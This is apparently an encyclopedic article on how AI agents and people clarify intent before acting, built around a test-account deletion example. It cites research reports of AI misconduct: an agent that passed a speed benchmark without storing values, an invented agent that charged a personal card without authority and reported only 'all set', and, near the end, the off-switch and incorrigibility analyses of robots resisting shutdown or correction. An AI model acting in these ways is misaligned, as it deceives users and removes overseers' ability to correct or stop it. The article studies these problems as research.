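# Two-way intent clarification between people and AI assistants

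## What is two-way intent clarification?

Two-way intent clarification is an exchange between a person and an AI assistant about what the person wants from a task. The assistant asks about anything important that the request leaves open, and the person checks the assistant's understanding and corrects it if necessary. This happens before the assistant acts, and again during the work if new doubts arise. Clarification has become more pressing as chatbots have given way to agents. An agent can send an email, book a flight or change a database itself, so a misunderstanding can now result in lost data rather than just a useless paragraph.

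Suppose an administrator at a software company tells an agent to "delete the old test accounts". Staff use these accounts to try out the product without affecting real customers. The administrator could mean every account tagged "test", because the testing is over, or only the test accounts that nobody has used for a year. A colleague would probably know which or ask, but an agent may start deleting accounts without checking.

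### Three goals and two gaps

The *intended goal* is what the person wants from the task, even if they haven't said it or fully worked it out. The *stated goal* is what they put into the request. The *inferred goal* is what the assistant takes the person to want, and acts on. A *goal mismatch* is any difference among these goals that would change what counts as a good result. If the administrator pictures the accounts being deleted in alphabetical order and the agent deletes them by date, that difference is not a goal mismatch.

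*CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask useful questions, formalizes the problem. Let G be the user's goal and h the history of the interaction so far, which carries only partial information about G. The agent has to choose its actions based on h, but the score of the finished episode τ is U(τ, G), its usefulness given the true goal. An episode in which the agent deletes every account tagged "test" scores well if the administrator meant the request one way and very badly if they meant it the other.

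A task can fail because the request misstates what the person wants or because the assistant misreads the request. Suppose the administrator wants the idle accounts gone but types "delete all accounts tagged test". The agent does exactly that and removes accounts that testers were using that morning. Being better at following instructions would not have helped. Now suppose the administrator types "delete the test accounts nobody has used for a year", and the agent misreads this and selects accounts by their creation date. The original wording, "delete the old test accounts", could lead to either failure. It is an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out something the assistant needs in order to choose between materially different actions, and anything the agent fills in is a guess.

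Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate both failures in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) with a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name. An agent asked to speed up the store raised its throughput sixfold without failing any correctness test. But the new version did not keep the values it was given. The values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so the program could recompute each one when a test called for it. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients supply, and the researchers admit that it had not occurred to them either. For the opposite failure, they imagine an agent that invents a requirement nobody wanted, such as deleting entries older than thirty days. They call both cases a "requirement gap", but the two are worth separating because different parts of the exchange repair them. A question from the assistant can bring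 out what the request omitted, whereas the person can catch an invented requirement before it does damage only by seeing the assistant's version of the goal.

People often close such gaps informally. In *Mind the Intent Gap*, Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026) describe how a developer given a ticket with little detail can remember earlier discussions or walk over and ask. An agent has only the text it receives and what it learned in training. It invents or ignores whatever is missing, and still returns a result that looks complete. Their account comes from work at one company of about 50 people, and they have not yet run the controlled experiment they plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, raises the same concern that an agent may satisfy a system's own evaluations and still fail the user, often in ways the user can hardly notice.

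The division into three goals resembles an earlier one in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), which separates the ideal specification (what a system's designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does once it is running). In the paper's example, the designers want a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. They write a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness, and then they watch what the robot does. Revealed behaviour is visible only after the system acts, but an assistant that uses ordinary language can tell the person what goal it has inferred before it acts, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

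People also don't always have a fully formed goal for the assistant to find. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) describe goals as partly latent, hierarchical, and subject to change as people act on them. The administrator may want the accounts removed to cut a licence bill or to tidy up before a security audit, and may never have considered which accounts that purpose covers. Molinaro and colleagues therefore propose that a system mark the goals it infers as provisional and let people endorse the ones that guide its help.

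The large developers want their models to serve the user's intended goal rather than just the literal request, at least on paper. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI asks that models go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness. A model cannot reliably achieve either aim by guessing alone, because its guess rests on the same incomplete request.

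### The exchange, step by step

The exchange starts with the *request*. Before deleting anything, the agent checks the user database and finds that some accounts tagged "test" have been idle for years, while testers logged into others this week. It now has reason for *doubt*, because the two readings of "old" pick out different accounts and a deletion may be hard to undo. To find out which goal is intended before acting on a guess, it asks a *clarifying question*. Should it remove every account tagged "test", or only those unused for a year? The *answer* is to remove only the unused ones.

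The administrator still does not know how the agent interpreted the answer. The agent therefore gives a *restatement*, which describes the goal in its own words: it will delete each account that is tagged "test" and has had no login in the past twelve months. Or it shows a *plan preview*, a list of proposed steps that the person can edit or approve: export a backup, delete the accounts on the attached list, and report back. The administrator reads this and realizes that several of the test accounts belong to scripts that check the payment system every night but never log in, so a search for logins would not show that they are in use. The administrator sends a one-line *correction*, and the agent changes its criterion. Neither had thought of the scripts when the agent asked its question, so without this step, even a good question and a truthful answer would have led to the wrong deletion.

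*Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that people talk to, uses the term *commitment boundary* for the point where an interpretation stops being provisional. At that point, the system writes the interpretation into its stored state, builds a plan on it, or turns it into a command that is ready to run. Until then, the administrator can correct a misunderstanding with a sentence. The *action* comes after the boundary, and once it has happened, the administrator has to restore the accounts from the backup, if there is one.

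The last step is a *re-check*. A database query can confirm that the listed accounts are gone, but *Voice Agents* points out that observing a state doesn't verify that the user's goal was met. A mistake may not show up until the next morning, when a tester cannot log in. In Tacheny and colleagues' method for software teams, small corrections send the work back to the building step, while a new understanding of the change sends it back to the stage where the team agrees on the change's intent. Restoring one account is a small correction. If the administrator discovers that the company actually needed a standing rule for expiring accounts, that is a new goal and the exchange starts over.

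Doubt can also arise partway through a task. If the agent finds a real customer's orders under an account tagged "test", it should stop and ask, even though the administrator has approved the plan. The person using the agent may not know the answer. Tacheny and colleagues note that in a team, someone from another discipline may have it. In this example, that could be the head of testing.

The eight steps can take fewer than eight messages. In an example from *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a user in New York has to get to a conference near Washington and tells a booking agent only that the flight should be "affordable and convenient". The agent guesses what that means and asks whether a flight from LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, departing between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work. This message combines the question and the restatement. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves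 at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria and asks for confirmation. The example is invented and comes from a position paper, so it illustrates the design but isn't evidence that the design works. Some requests need no exchange. *CLEAT* treats clarification as a way to inform decisions about the task, never as a goal in itself, and an agent that already knows which accounts the administrator means gains nothing by asking.

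### Permission and feedback

Some agents stop before a risky step and ask for *permission*, which differs from clarification because the person only allows or refuses a single action. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to delete old records, and the agent shows a dialog box with the words "Delete these records?" The administrator can't see from this question how the agent understood "old", and if they have idle accounts in mind, they will click yes even if the agent has selected different records.

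An agent can also understand a request but act without the authority to do so. In another of Long and Chilton's invented cases, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable one, discovers that the company payment account has expired, pays with the user's personal card, which the booking page had on file, and reports only that all is set. The agent understood which flight the user wanted but had no authority to decide who would pay. A plan preview can both check the agent's understanding and ask for the person's authorization, provided it shows the goal as well as the commands.

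*Feedback* is a judgement on finished work, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers. Developers train models on it. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. This training may well give an assistant better habits, including asking questions. But the person with the test accounts is seldom one of the raters, and a bad rating does not restore what the agent has already deleted. A re-check also comes after the work, but its result goes straight back into the same task.

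*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes agreement on what the AI should do (specification alignment), agreement on how it should do it (process alignment), and support for the user in verifying and understanding the result (evaluation alignment). For example, when a user types "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might specify that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. Naming the libraries it will use is part of process alignment, and letting the user try the code in a sandbox is part of evaluation alignment. Two-way clarification is mostly about specification, but it draws on the other two because a person may recognise that a goal is wrong only after seeing the steps it leads to or the result.

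### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Psychologists of language have studied how people reach this kind of certainty in ordinary conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share their *common ground*, and the process of adding to it *grounding*. In their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when one person has presented an utterance and the other has accepted it by giving evidence of having understood. The two carry on until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes".

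To show how it understood a request, an assistant has to restate it in its own words. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. In one of their recorded conversations, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the other asks, "Joe Wright you mean?" By using a new description, the second speaker checks whether they have the same man in mind. Callers to British directory enquiries, by contrast, repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, because they needed the exact digits. An agent that replies "OK, I will delete the old test accounts" likewise shows that it received the words, but not how it interpreted "old".

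Clark and Brennan also explain why sensible people make vague requests. Partners in a conversation try to minimise their joint effort, and it often takes less work to offer a rough phrase and let the listener help repair it than to compose a perfect one. "Delete the old test accounts" would therefore be an efficient thing to say to a colleague, but it becomes dangerous when the listener doesn't help clarify it. In conversation, the listener's next move is good evidence of whether they understood, because a wrong answer shows the speaker that there was a misunderstanding. If that move is a deletion, the speaker gets this evidence too late to prevent the mistake.

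Software that asked before acting is also older than today's language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for programs that share the initiative with their users. A program should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals, resolve important doubts through dialogue while weighing the disruption of needless questions, and let the user refine its results. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. It read the message the user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and the expected benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment that the user could edit before saving. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. LookOut could therefore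 both ask questions and make guesses that the user could correct, but it had to settle little more than whether the user wanted help with the calendar. An agent with access to a company's systems faces a far larger range of possible goals, many of which have no ready-made form where the user can correct its guesses.

The broader term "bidirectional human-AI alignment" is now common in the research literature. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, defines it as two connected processes. The first aligns AI to humans by building what people specify into the training, steering and customising of systems. The second aligns humans to AI by helping people and society to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it, including people who never use an AI system but are affected by one. Two-way intent clarification is much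 narrower, because it concerns a particular task and the people who want it done. "Two-way" here means that each side checks the other's account of the goal. The administrator may learn something about the agent along the way, such as that it counts logins and overlooks scripts, but how society adapts to such agents is outside the term's scope.

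## Why do people's requests differ from what they want?

An administrator who types "delete the old test accounts" is turning a goal into a command, and the command can leave out part of the goal. The information scientist Robert Taylor described four stages of this process in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), drawing on interviews with librarians and information specialists. The *visceral need* is a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words. The *conscious need* is a rambling description of it in the person's head, and the *formalized need* is a clear statement of the question. The *compromised need* is the question the person finally asks the librarian, reshaped to suit what they think the library can supply.

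The administrator might first feel that the software bill is too high, then suspect that many accounts are unused, then wonder which ones the company could do without. Because the agent can delete things, the administrator phrases the request as an order to delete. Taylor's interviews don't show how often people lose something between these stages. But his account distinguishes a person who knows what they want and says it badly from one who hasn't worked it out yet, even though both may type the same words.

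### A taxonomy of faulty requests

Most research on agents has dealt with people who know what they want. In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that language models could solve with good instructions, then damaged the instructions in controlled ways. They sorted the damage into four families, drawing partly on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, sufficiently informative and clear. The examples below are shortened from their test set.

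| Family | What goes wrong | Original request | Faulty request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The goal is hard to pick out | How many nations won no silver medals? | The same question, after a remark about technology stocks |
| Premise | The request assumes something false | Statistics on media sources | Statistics on media sources that published leaks about a Mars colony mission that never existed |
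| Parameter | A needed detail is missing, or a stray one gets in the way | How often did Brazil score in the game on November 6th? | How often did Brazil score in the game? |
| Expression | The wording is vague or has several meanings | Statistics on media sources | Figures on "press bodies" |

The families divide further into eleven fault types. Expression, for example, covers words with two meanings, sentences with two possible structures, unclear references, and vague or subjective terms such as "old". Language models wrote the faulty versions, and some contain wording few people would use, such as "moon cycle" for a month. The taxonomy therefore describes what can go wrong, but the test set does not show how often each fault occurs in practice.

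A fault in a request's wording doesn't always produce a goal mismatch. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called Drift-Bench++, which checks whether each fault makes a difference. For a shopping request, for example, the check compares the products that match the literal request with those that satisfy the shopper's intended goal. If the shopper leaves out a requirement, the literal request should match every product that satisfies the goal, plus others. If they add a requirement they don't really hold, it should match fewer products, and if they give a wrong value, it should match a different set. An ambiguous request should have at least two readings that match different sets of products, one of which is the set that satisfies the goal. If the shopper rambles or asks indirectly, the literal request should still match the same products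 as the goal.

In one of their examples, a shopper wants black, wide-leg jeans in a particular size and fit for under $20, and 14 products qualify. When the shopper asks for "options that fit my budget" instead of giving the price, 25 products qualify, including 11 that the shopper would reject. By contrast, the answer to the question about silver medals stays the same even if the person talks about the stock market first. The assistant has to pick out the question from the irrelevant text, but it doesn't need to ask for clarification.

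### Omitted details and ambiguous wording

People leave out details that they expect the listener to know or ask about, as a colleague would. The missing detail can be the purpose of the request. Molinaro and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a summary of a report and might need one format to prepare for a meeting but another to draft a proposal. However, they also cite research on long tasks in which people gave AI systems more detailed and prescriptive instructions than they gave human collaborators, because they expected the AI to have weaker judgement. Even then, people can only spell out the details that they notice are missing.

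Ambiguity is hard to notice for a similar reason, since speakers already know which meaning they intend. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked people to read aloud sentences with two meanings, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". Each speaker tried to convey one meaning to a listener and then judged whether the listener had understood it. Although the speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, they thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* reports that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, so the speakers had succeeded only 61% of the time. Other participants, who knew the intended meaning but only heard recordings, estimated that the speakers had succeeded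 56% of the time, so speaking the words seems to make them sound clearer to the speaker.

Schonwlad gives the best-known figure from this experiment, writing that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong in 46% of cases. This is inconsistent with the other percentages. The figures do fit together if 46% is the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice, which would mean they were wrong about roughly a quarter of the sentences they thought had been understood. Either way, the experimenters chose ambiguous sentences and gave listeners no surrounding story, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday requests. The more useful finding is that speakers overestimate how well they are understood. This bias also appears in writing, where there is no tone of voice to help. The University of Chicago's *All research*, an overview of related studies, explains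 that the writer of a sarcastic email "hears" the sarcasm and expects the reader to hear it too. The overestimation was even greater between close friends.

Listeners are no better at judging their own understanding. In Keysar and Henly's experiment, they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later study in which Chinese listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning of ambiguous phrases 85% of the time, an overestimate of 41 percentage points. So even a sincere "understood" is weak evidence that the listener has understood.

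### False beliefs about the situation

Sometimes a request is clear, complete and sincere, but the person is mistaken about the facts. One shopper in Drift-Bench++ wants a navy rug but asks for charcoal, assuming that the shop has no navy ones. The shop sells six suitable navy rugs, but an assistant that follows the request will choose from seven charcoal ones. The taxonomy calls this a *false presupposition*. In a simple *factual error*, the request contains a wrong name or value, as when somebody who wants a United Airlines flight asks for Pan Am, which no longer exists.

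Asking for more detail about the rug is unlikely to uncover such a belief, because the shopper would happily describe the shade of charcoal. The assistant has to compare the request with the catalogue and report that navy is available. False beliefs can do more harm when an agent can change things. An administrator may believe that no customer uses an account tagged "test", and Bao and colleagues warn that acting on a false premise can have irreversible effects.

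### A means that does not serve the end

A person can also be right about the current situation but wrong about what the requested action will achieve. Suppose the administrator wants to delete idle accounts to cut the licence bill, but the company pays a flat fee for any number of accounts. The agent could correctly identify and safely delete every idle account, and the bill would stay the same. Nothing in the user database would reveal the problem, because the administrator's mistake is assuming that fewer accounts would mean a lower bill.

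A person's goals can also conflict. Molinaro and colleagues use the term *counterfinality* for an action that advances one goal and impedes another. Deleting the accounts might tidy the system for a security audit but also remove the login history that the auditors have asked to see. The Drift-Bench taxonomy does not cover such cases, because the benchmark treats the original, undamaged request as the true goal, even if that request was a poor choice.

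Expertise doesn't remove this problem, as older work on reinforcement learning illustrates. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a person writes the *reward function* that determines what earns it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox, Shah and colleagues watched experts write reward functions for a simple simulated creature that needed food and water. The task was to keep the creature from being hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it was on its own, but the program maximises the *total* reward over time. A small reward for not being thirsty seems sensible at any single moment, but if the creature collects it at every step, it may earn more by drinking than by going to find food.

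The researchers also found that experts tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm, so the same reward could work badly with another. The experts had a precise language to write in and could test their work as they went, but they still wrote down goals that differed from the task, which shows that an exact goal can be the wrong one. Today's assistants take requests in ordinary language and can use general knowledge to guess the purpose, so the experiment doesn't predict how often they will go wrong.

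### Preferences not yet formed

If the agent asks how long an account must be idle to count as "old", the administrator may have no number in mind. Even if they answer with one, they may have only just chosen it.

Paul Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when somebody asks for it, and that the method of asking influences the result. The work he reviewed included *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair gave a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet when asked to pick, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each was worth. Someone with a settled preference should favour the same bet both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic later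 found the same pattern among gamblers playing for money in a Las Vegas casino.

Some preferences are settled in advance, such as a vegetarian's preference not to eat meat. Constructing preferences on the spot matters most when the choice is unfamiliar or involves a trade-off, such as between a cheap flight and a convenient one. People can also overlook some of their own aims. Molinaro and colleagues cite 2008 work by Bond and colleagues, in which people describing what mattered to them in a decision often left out objectives they later recognised as important. Some of those decisions were about the strategy of whole organisations, where one might expect people to have thought harder.

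### Goals that change during the work

Even a well-stated goal can change before the assistant finishes. Zhang and colleagues sort these changes into four kinds, using the example of the shopper looking for black jeans. The shopper may add a requirement, such as faux fur (*refinement*), or drop one, such as the size (*relaxation*). They may also swap black for grey (*substitution*) or move on to a different shopping task (*pivot*). A change can matter even when the number of options stays the same, since dropping the size still leaves 14 possible purchases, but different ones.

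People sometimes change their minds without saying so. Someone may see the first few results, decide that grey would be nicer, and say only that these aren't quite right. The assistant then knows what the person wanted earlier but not what they want now. Sometimes the assistant's own question prompts the person to reconsider. A change of mind can be hard to tell from an omission that the person has just noticed, because in both cases a new requirement appears in a later message. After an omission, the assistant should check its earlier steps against the new requirement, but after a change of mind, those steps were right at the time and the person may want to keep some of them.

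### How common is the problem in use?

The faults in benchmarks are planted deliberately, so only records of real use can show how often such faults arise. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on an unnamed commercial platform, where agents use browsers, files and other tools to carry out long tasks for customers. Of the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between what the user had communicated and what they wanted. The researchers found all four fault families and all four kinds of goal change. Sessions with misalignment also took more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable sessions without it.

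The sessions came from a sample the platform already collected to monitor quality. For each session, it had recorded what the user explicitly asked for and what the context implied, and had scored the agent's work from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including task completion and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues kept only sessions with at least two messages from the user, because a correction can't show up in a single message. Two language models from different developers then judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request, and if so, how. The researchers did not count approvals, answers to the agent's requests for information, or ordinary next steps as misalignment.

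The percentage applies only to the sessions on which both judges agreed, so multiplying it by 16,596 doesn't give the number of misaligned sessions. Agreement is probably easier to reach in clear-cut cases, and the disputed ones could contain more misalignment or less. The figure also leaves out everyone who sent one message and left, whether satisfied or fed up, so it doesn't describe all use of the platform. The method depends on users noticing a problem and saying so. If an agent deleted the wrong accounts and the administrator found out a week later, the session would look fine. Two language models can also make the same mistake. For example, both could mistake a user's new idea for a correction of the original request.

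Misunderstandings can cause extra work, but they may not fully explain the link with cost and quality. Difficult tasks may produce both more misunderstandings and more tool calls, and matching the sessions may not entirely remove that difference. The researchers describe the quality scores as human scores but keep the scoring procedure confidential. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the data. Corrections and changes of goal were a regular part of longer sessions on this one platform, but the rate could be quite different elsewhere. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these cases an earlier question would have prevented.

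### Which faults can a question repair?

A clarifying question works best when the person already knows the answer. Someone who asks how often Brazil scored "in the game" knows which game they watched, and a shopper knows roughly what they can spend. The assistant only has to notice what is missing and ask. A question also works for ambiguous wording, provided the assistant notices the second reading.

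When the person has a false belief, their answer to a question may be wrong. The assistant has to supply a fact first, for instance that navy rugs are in stock, and can then ask whether the person still wants charcoal. When the person has chosen a poor means to their goal, the assistant needs to ask what the goal is. The administrator can say that the aim is to save money, but the agent may be better placed to look up the licence terms, which determine whether deletion will save any. When the person's goal has changed, the answer the assistant already has is out of date, so it may have to ask again about something it thought was settled.

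People can't report a preference they haven't formed. Asked "How old is old?", the administrator may give a number, but might have given a different one if the agent had first listed the accounts that each cut-off would remove. Showing the consequences of a few options helps the person form a preference, and a small, reversible step lets them find out what they want with little risk. The assistant should treat the answer as provisional, since the person may well revise it once they see the result.

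Current tests mostly leave out people who have not yet thought about a detail of their request. Some of the simulated users in Bao and colleagues' benchmark are indecisive and reply with lines such as "What do you think would work best here?", but the program simulating them has the complete original request. In Drift-Bench++, the most evasive simulated user withholds half of the answers it could give, but it must reveal a requirement if the agent asks about it twice in a row. These simulated users have answers to give, while a real administrator who has never thought about the cut-off will not have one ready, however often the agent asks.

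## When should an assistant ask instead of acting?

Answering a question takes the administrator time and interrupts their other work, even when they already know the answer. If the agent asked about every detail, having it delete the accounts would save the administrator little effort. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to weigh the interruption against the damage a wrong guess could do.

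### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. The *value of information* measures how much that change is worth. It is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. If U is the result, a an action, m the answer and c the cost, then:

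net value of asking = E over m [ max over a of E(U | a, m) ] − max over a of E(U | a) − c

In the first term the agent hears the answer and then chooses. In the second it has to choose without it.

Suppose the agent sees two readings of "delete the old test accounts" and is 80% confident that the administrator means the accounts unused for a year. Deleting the right accounts earns 10 points. Deleting the wrong ones loses 40 if there is no backup and 2 if there is one. Doing nothing scores 0, asking loses 1, and we assume for now that the administrator always answers correctly. Without a backup, acting has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Asking scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the agent deletes the right accounts whichever answer it gets.

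| Confidence | Backup? | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 0 | 9 |
| 80% | Yes | 7.6 | 9 |
| 95% | No | 7.5 | 9 |
| 95% | Yes | 9.4 | 9 |

The agent should act at once only when it is 95% confident and has a backup. With these invented numbers, asking is better whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 50 without a backup, or 1 in 12 with one. A rule like "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would let the agent go ahead in some cases where it should ask, because it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

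Answers can be wrong, for instance because the administrator has a false belief about the accounts. Suppose the answer is right only 90% of the time, there is no backup, and the agent starts out 80% confident in its first reading. In 74% of cases the answer supports that reading, which raises the agent's confidence to about 97%, so it should delete the accounts. In the other 26% the answer contradicts the first reading, but the agent can be only 69% confident in the second. Deleting would then lose more than 5 points on average, so the agent should do nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 − 1 = 5.4 points on average, while an agent that followed every answer would average only 4.

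Doing nothing avoids the damage but leaves the job undone, so a second check could help. If it also subtracted 1 from the result and always revealed the truth, checking every time would raise the expected result from 5.4 to 8. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from cases where the answer surprised the agent, so those are most worth checking again. A real second check would add less, especially if the same person repeats a mistake. For example, an administrator who wrongly believes that nobody uses an account may well approve its deletion twice.

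An answer that takes no time, effort or money to get can't make the expected result worse, because the agent can ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) restate the proof of this long-known result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The result holds only if the agent updates its beliefs correctly and the question doesn't change which actions are available or what they are worth. The second condition fails if a deadline passes while a question goes unanswered overnight.

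### A game with one shared objective

The points in this example measure what the administrator gains or loses, but the agent treats them as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalized this arrangement, now usually called an *assistance game*, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). On each turn, a person and a robot act, see what the other did, and both receive the person's reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows, though both know how likely each value of θ was at the start. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get them coffee but doesn't start wanting any itself.

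This game gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. The robot would learn only that they prefer paperclips, and if it considered every strength of preference equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04 on their own items but shows the robot that they hardly care which it makes. People may therefore act differently to inform an assistant than they would alone, and the assistant has to allow for this when it interprets their actions.

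The model assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes. It therefore doesn't fit an administrator who hasn't decided how old is "old", or a shopper who changes their mind halfway through. The best joint strategy also requires the person and the assistant to coordinate perfectly in advance. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger games solvable and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally, but their method still requires the person to know the whole objective. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that the assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior, the initial probability of each reward the person might have.

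### The off-switch result

A robot that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

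Let U be the action's value to the person. If the robot acts at once, the average value is the average of U, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, a rational person who knows U will allow the action only when it isn't harmful, so the average value is the average of max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It helps for the same reason as asking a question when asking has no drawbacks, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

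In the test accounts example, asking for this kind of permission helps less than asking which accounts to delete. At 80% confidence with no backup, permission yields an expected 8 points before subtracting the points lost by asking, compared with 10 for the question, because a refusal prevents the wrong deletion but doesn't tell the agent what to delete instead. With a backup, acting without asking yields an expected 7.6 points. Permission raises this only to 8, which doesn't make up for the 1 point lost by asking, whereas the question raises it to 10. So when there is a backup, the agent should ask which accounts to delete if it can, and otherwise go ahead without asking permission.

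The result depends on the person understanding what the robot is about to do. Somebody who sees only "Delete these records?" doesn't know the value of U. People also make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting:

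Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely track what is good for them. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing by waiting, and it loses whenever the person makes a mistake.

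Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra caution reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people with limited rationality. It finds that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, and notes that a person and a robot are unlikely to have the same prior in practice.

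### When the assistant is wrong about its own doubt

These calculations use the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the agent is 99% sure which accounts to delete but is right only 80% of the time in situations like this one. Without a backup, it calculates an expected value of 9.5 for acting and 9 for asking, so it deletes the accounts, even though the true expected value of deleting them is 0.

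Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such an error can defeat the off-switch result. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that yields either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the person orders, and it has no incentive to obey a shutdown button. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game, which exceeds the best possible gain of 2. If engineers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can expect 0.9 points per game, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that should work even if the robot's beliefs and goals are wrong.

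Carey also considers a robot that follows orders for a trial period and takes over only if it has learned to predict them. This fails if the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. The agent that counts logins has this problem. When told to "delete the unused ones", it finds that the order fits its definition of "unused" and deletes the accounts that the payment scripts need.

A broader objection is called *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and covers an exchange about it between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance-game papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A capable robot could refuse to be switched off, learn everything worth learning about what people want, and then act on its conclusions. By then, it would learn nothing new from a person's protest.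 A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now. Uncertainty would then protect people only while the robot was still learning from them, and if its conclusions were wrong, nobody could correct it. The original off-switch paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that its robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision.

Russell replies that the objection assumes a robot that is certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior had ruled out the truth. A robot that kept every possible goal open would act cautiously, observe and ask permission. Unless further observation was guaranteed to be harmless, the robot could also announce its plan to keep observing and let people veto it. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen well before it is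 certain. In his view, any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. The blog's author thinks the disagreement is about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people's values that no evidence would correct.

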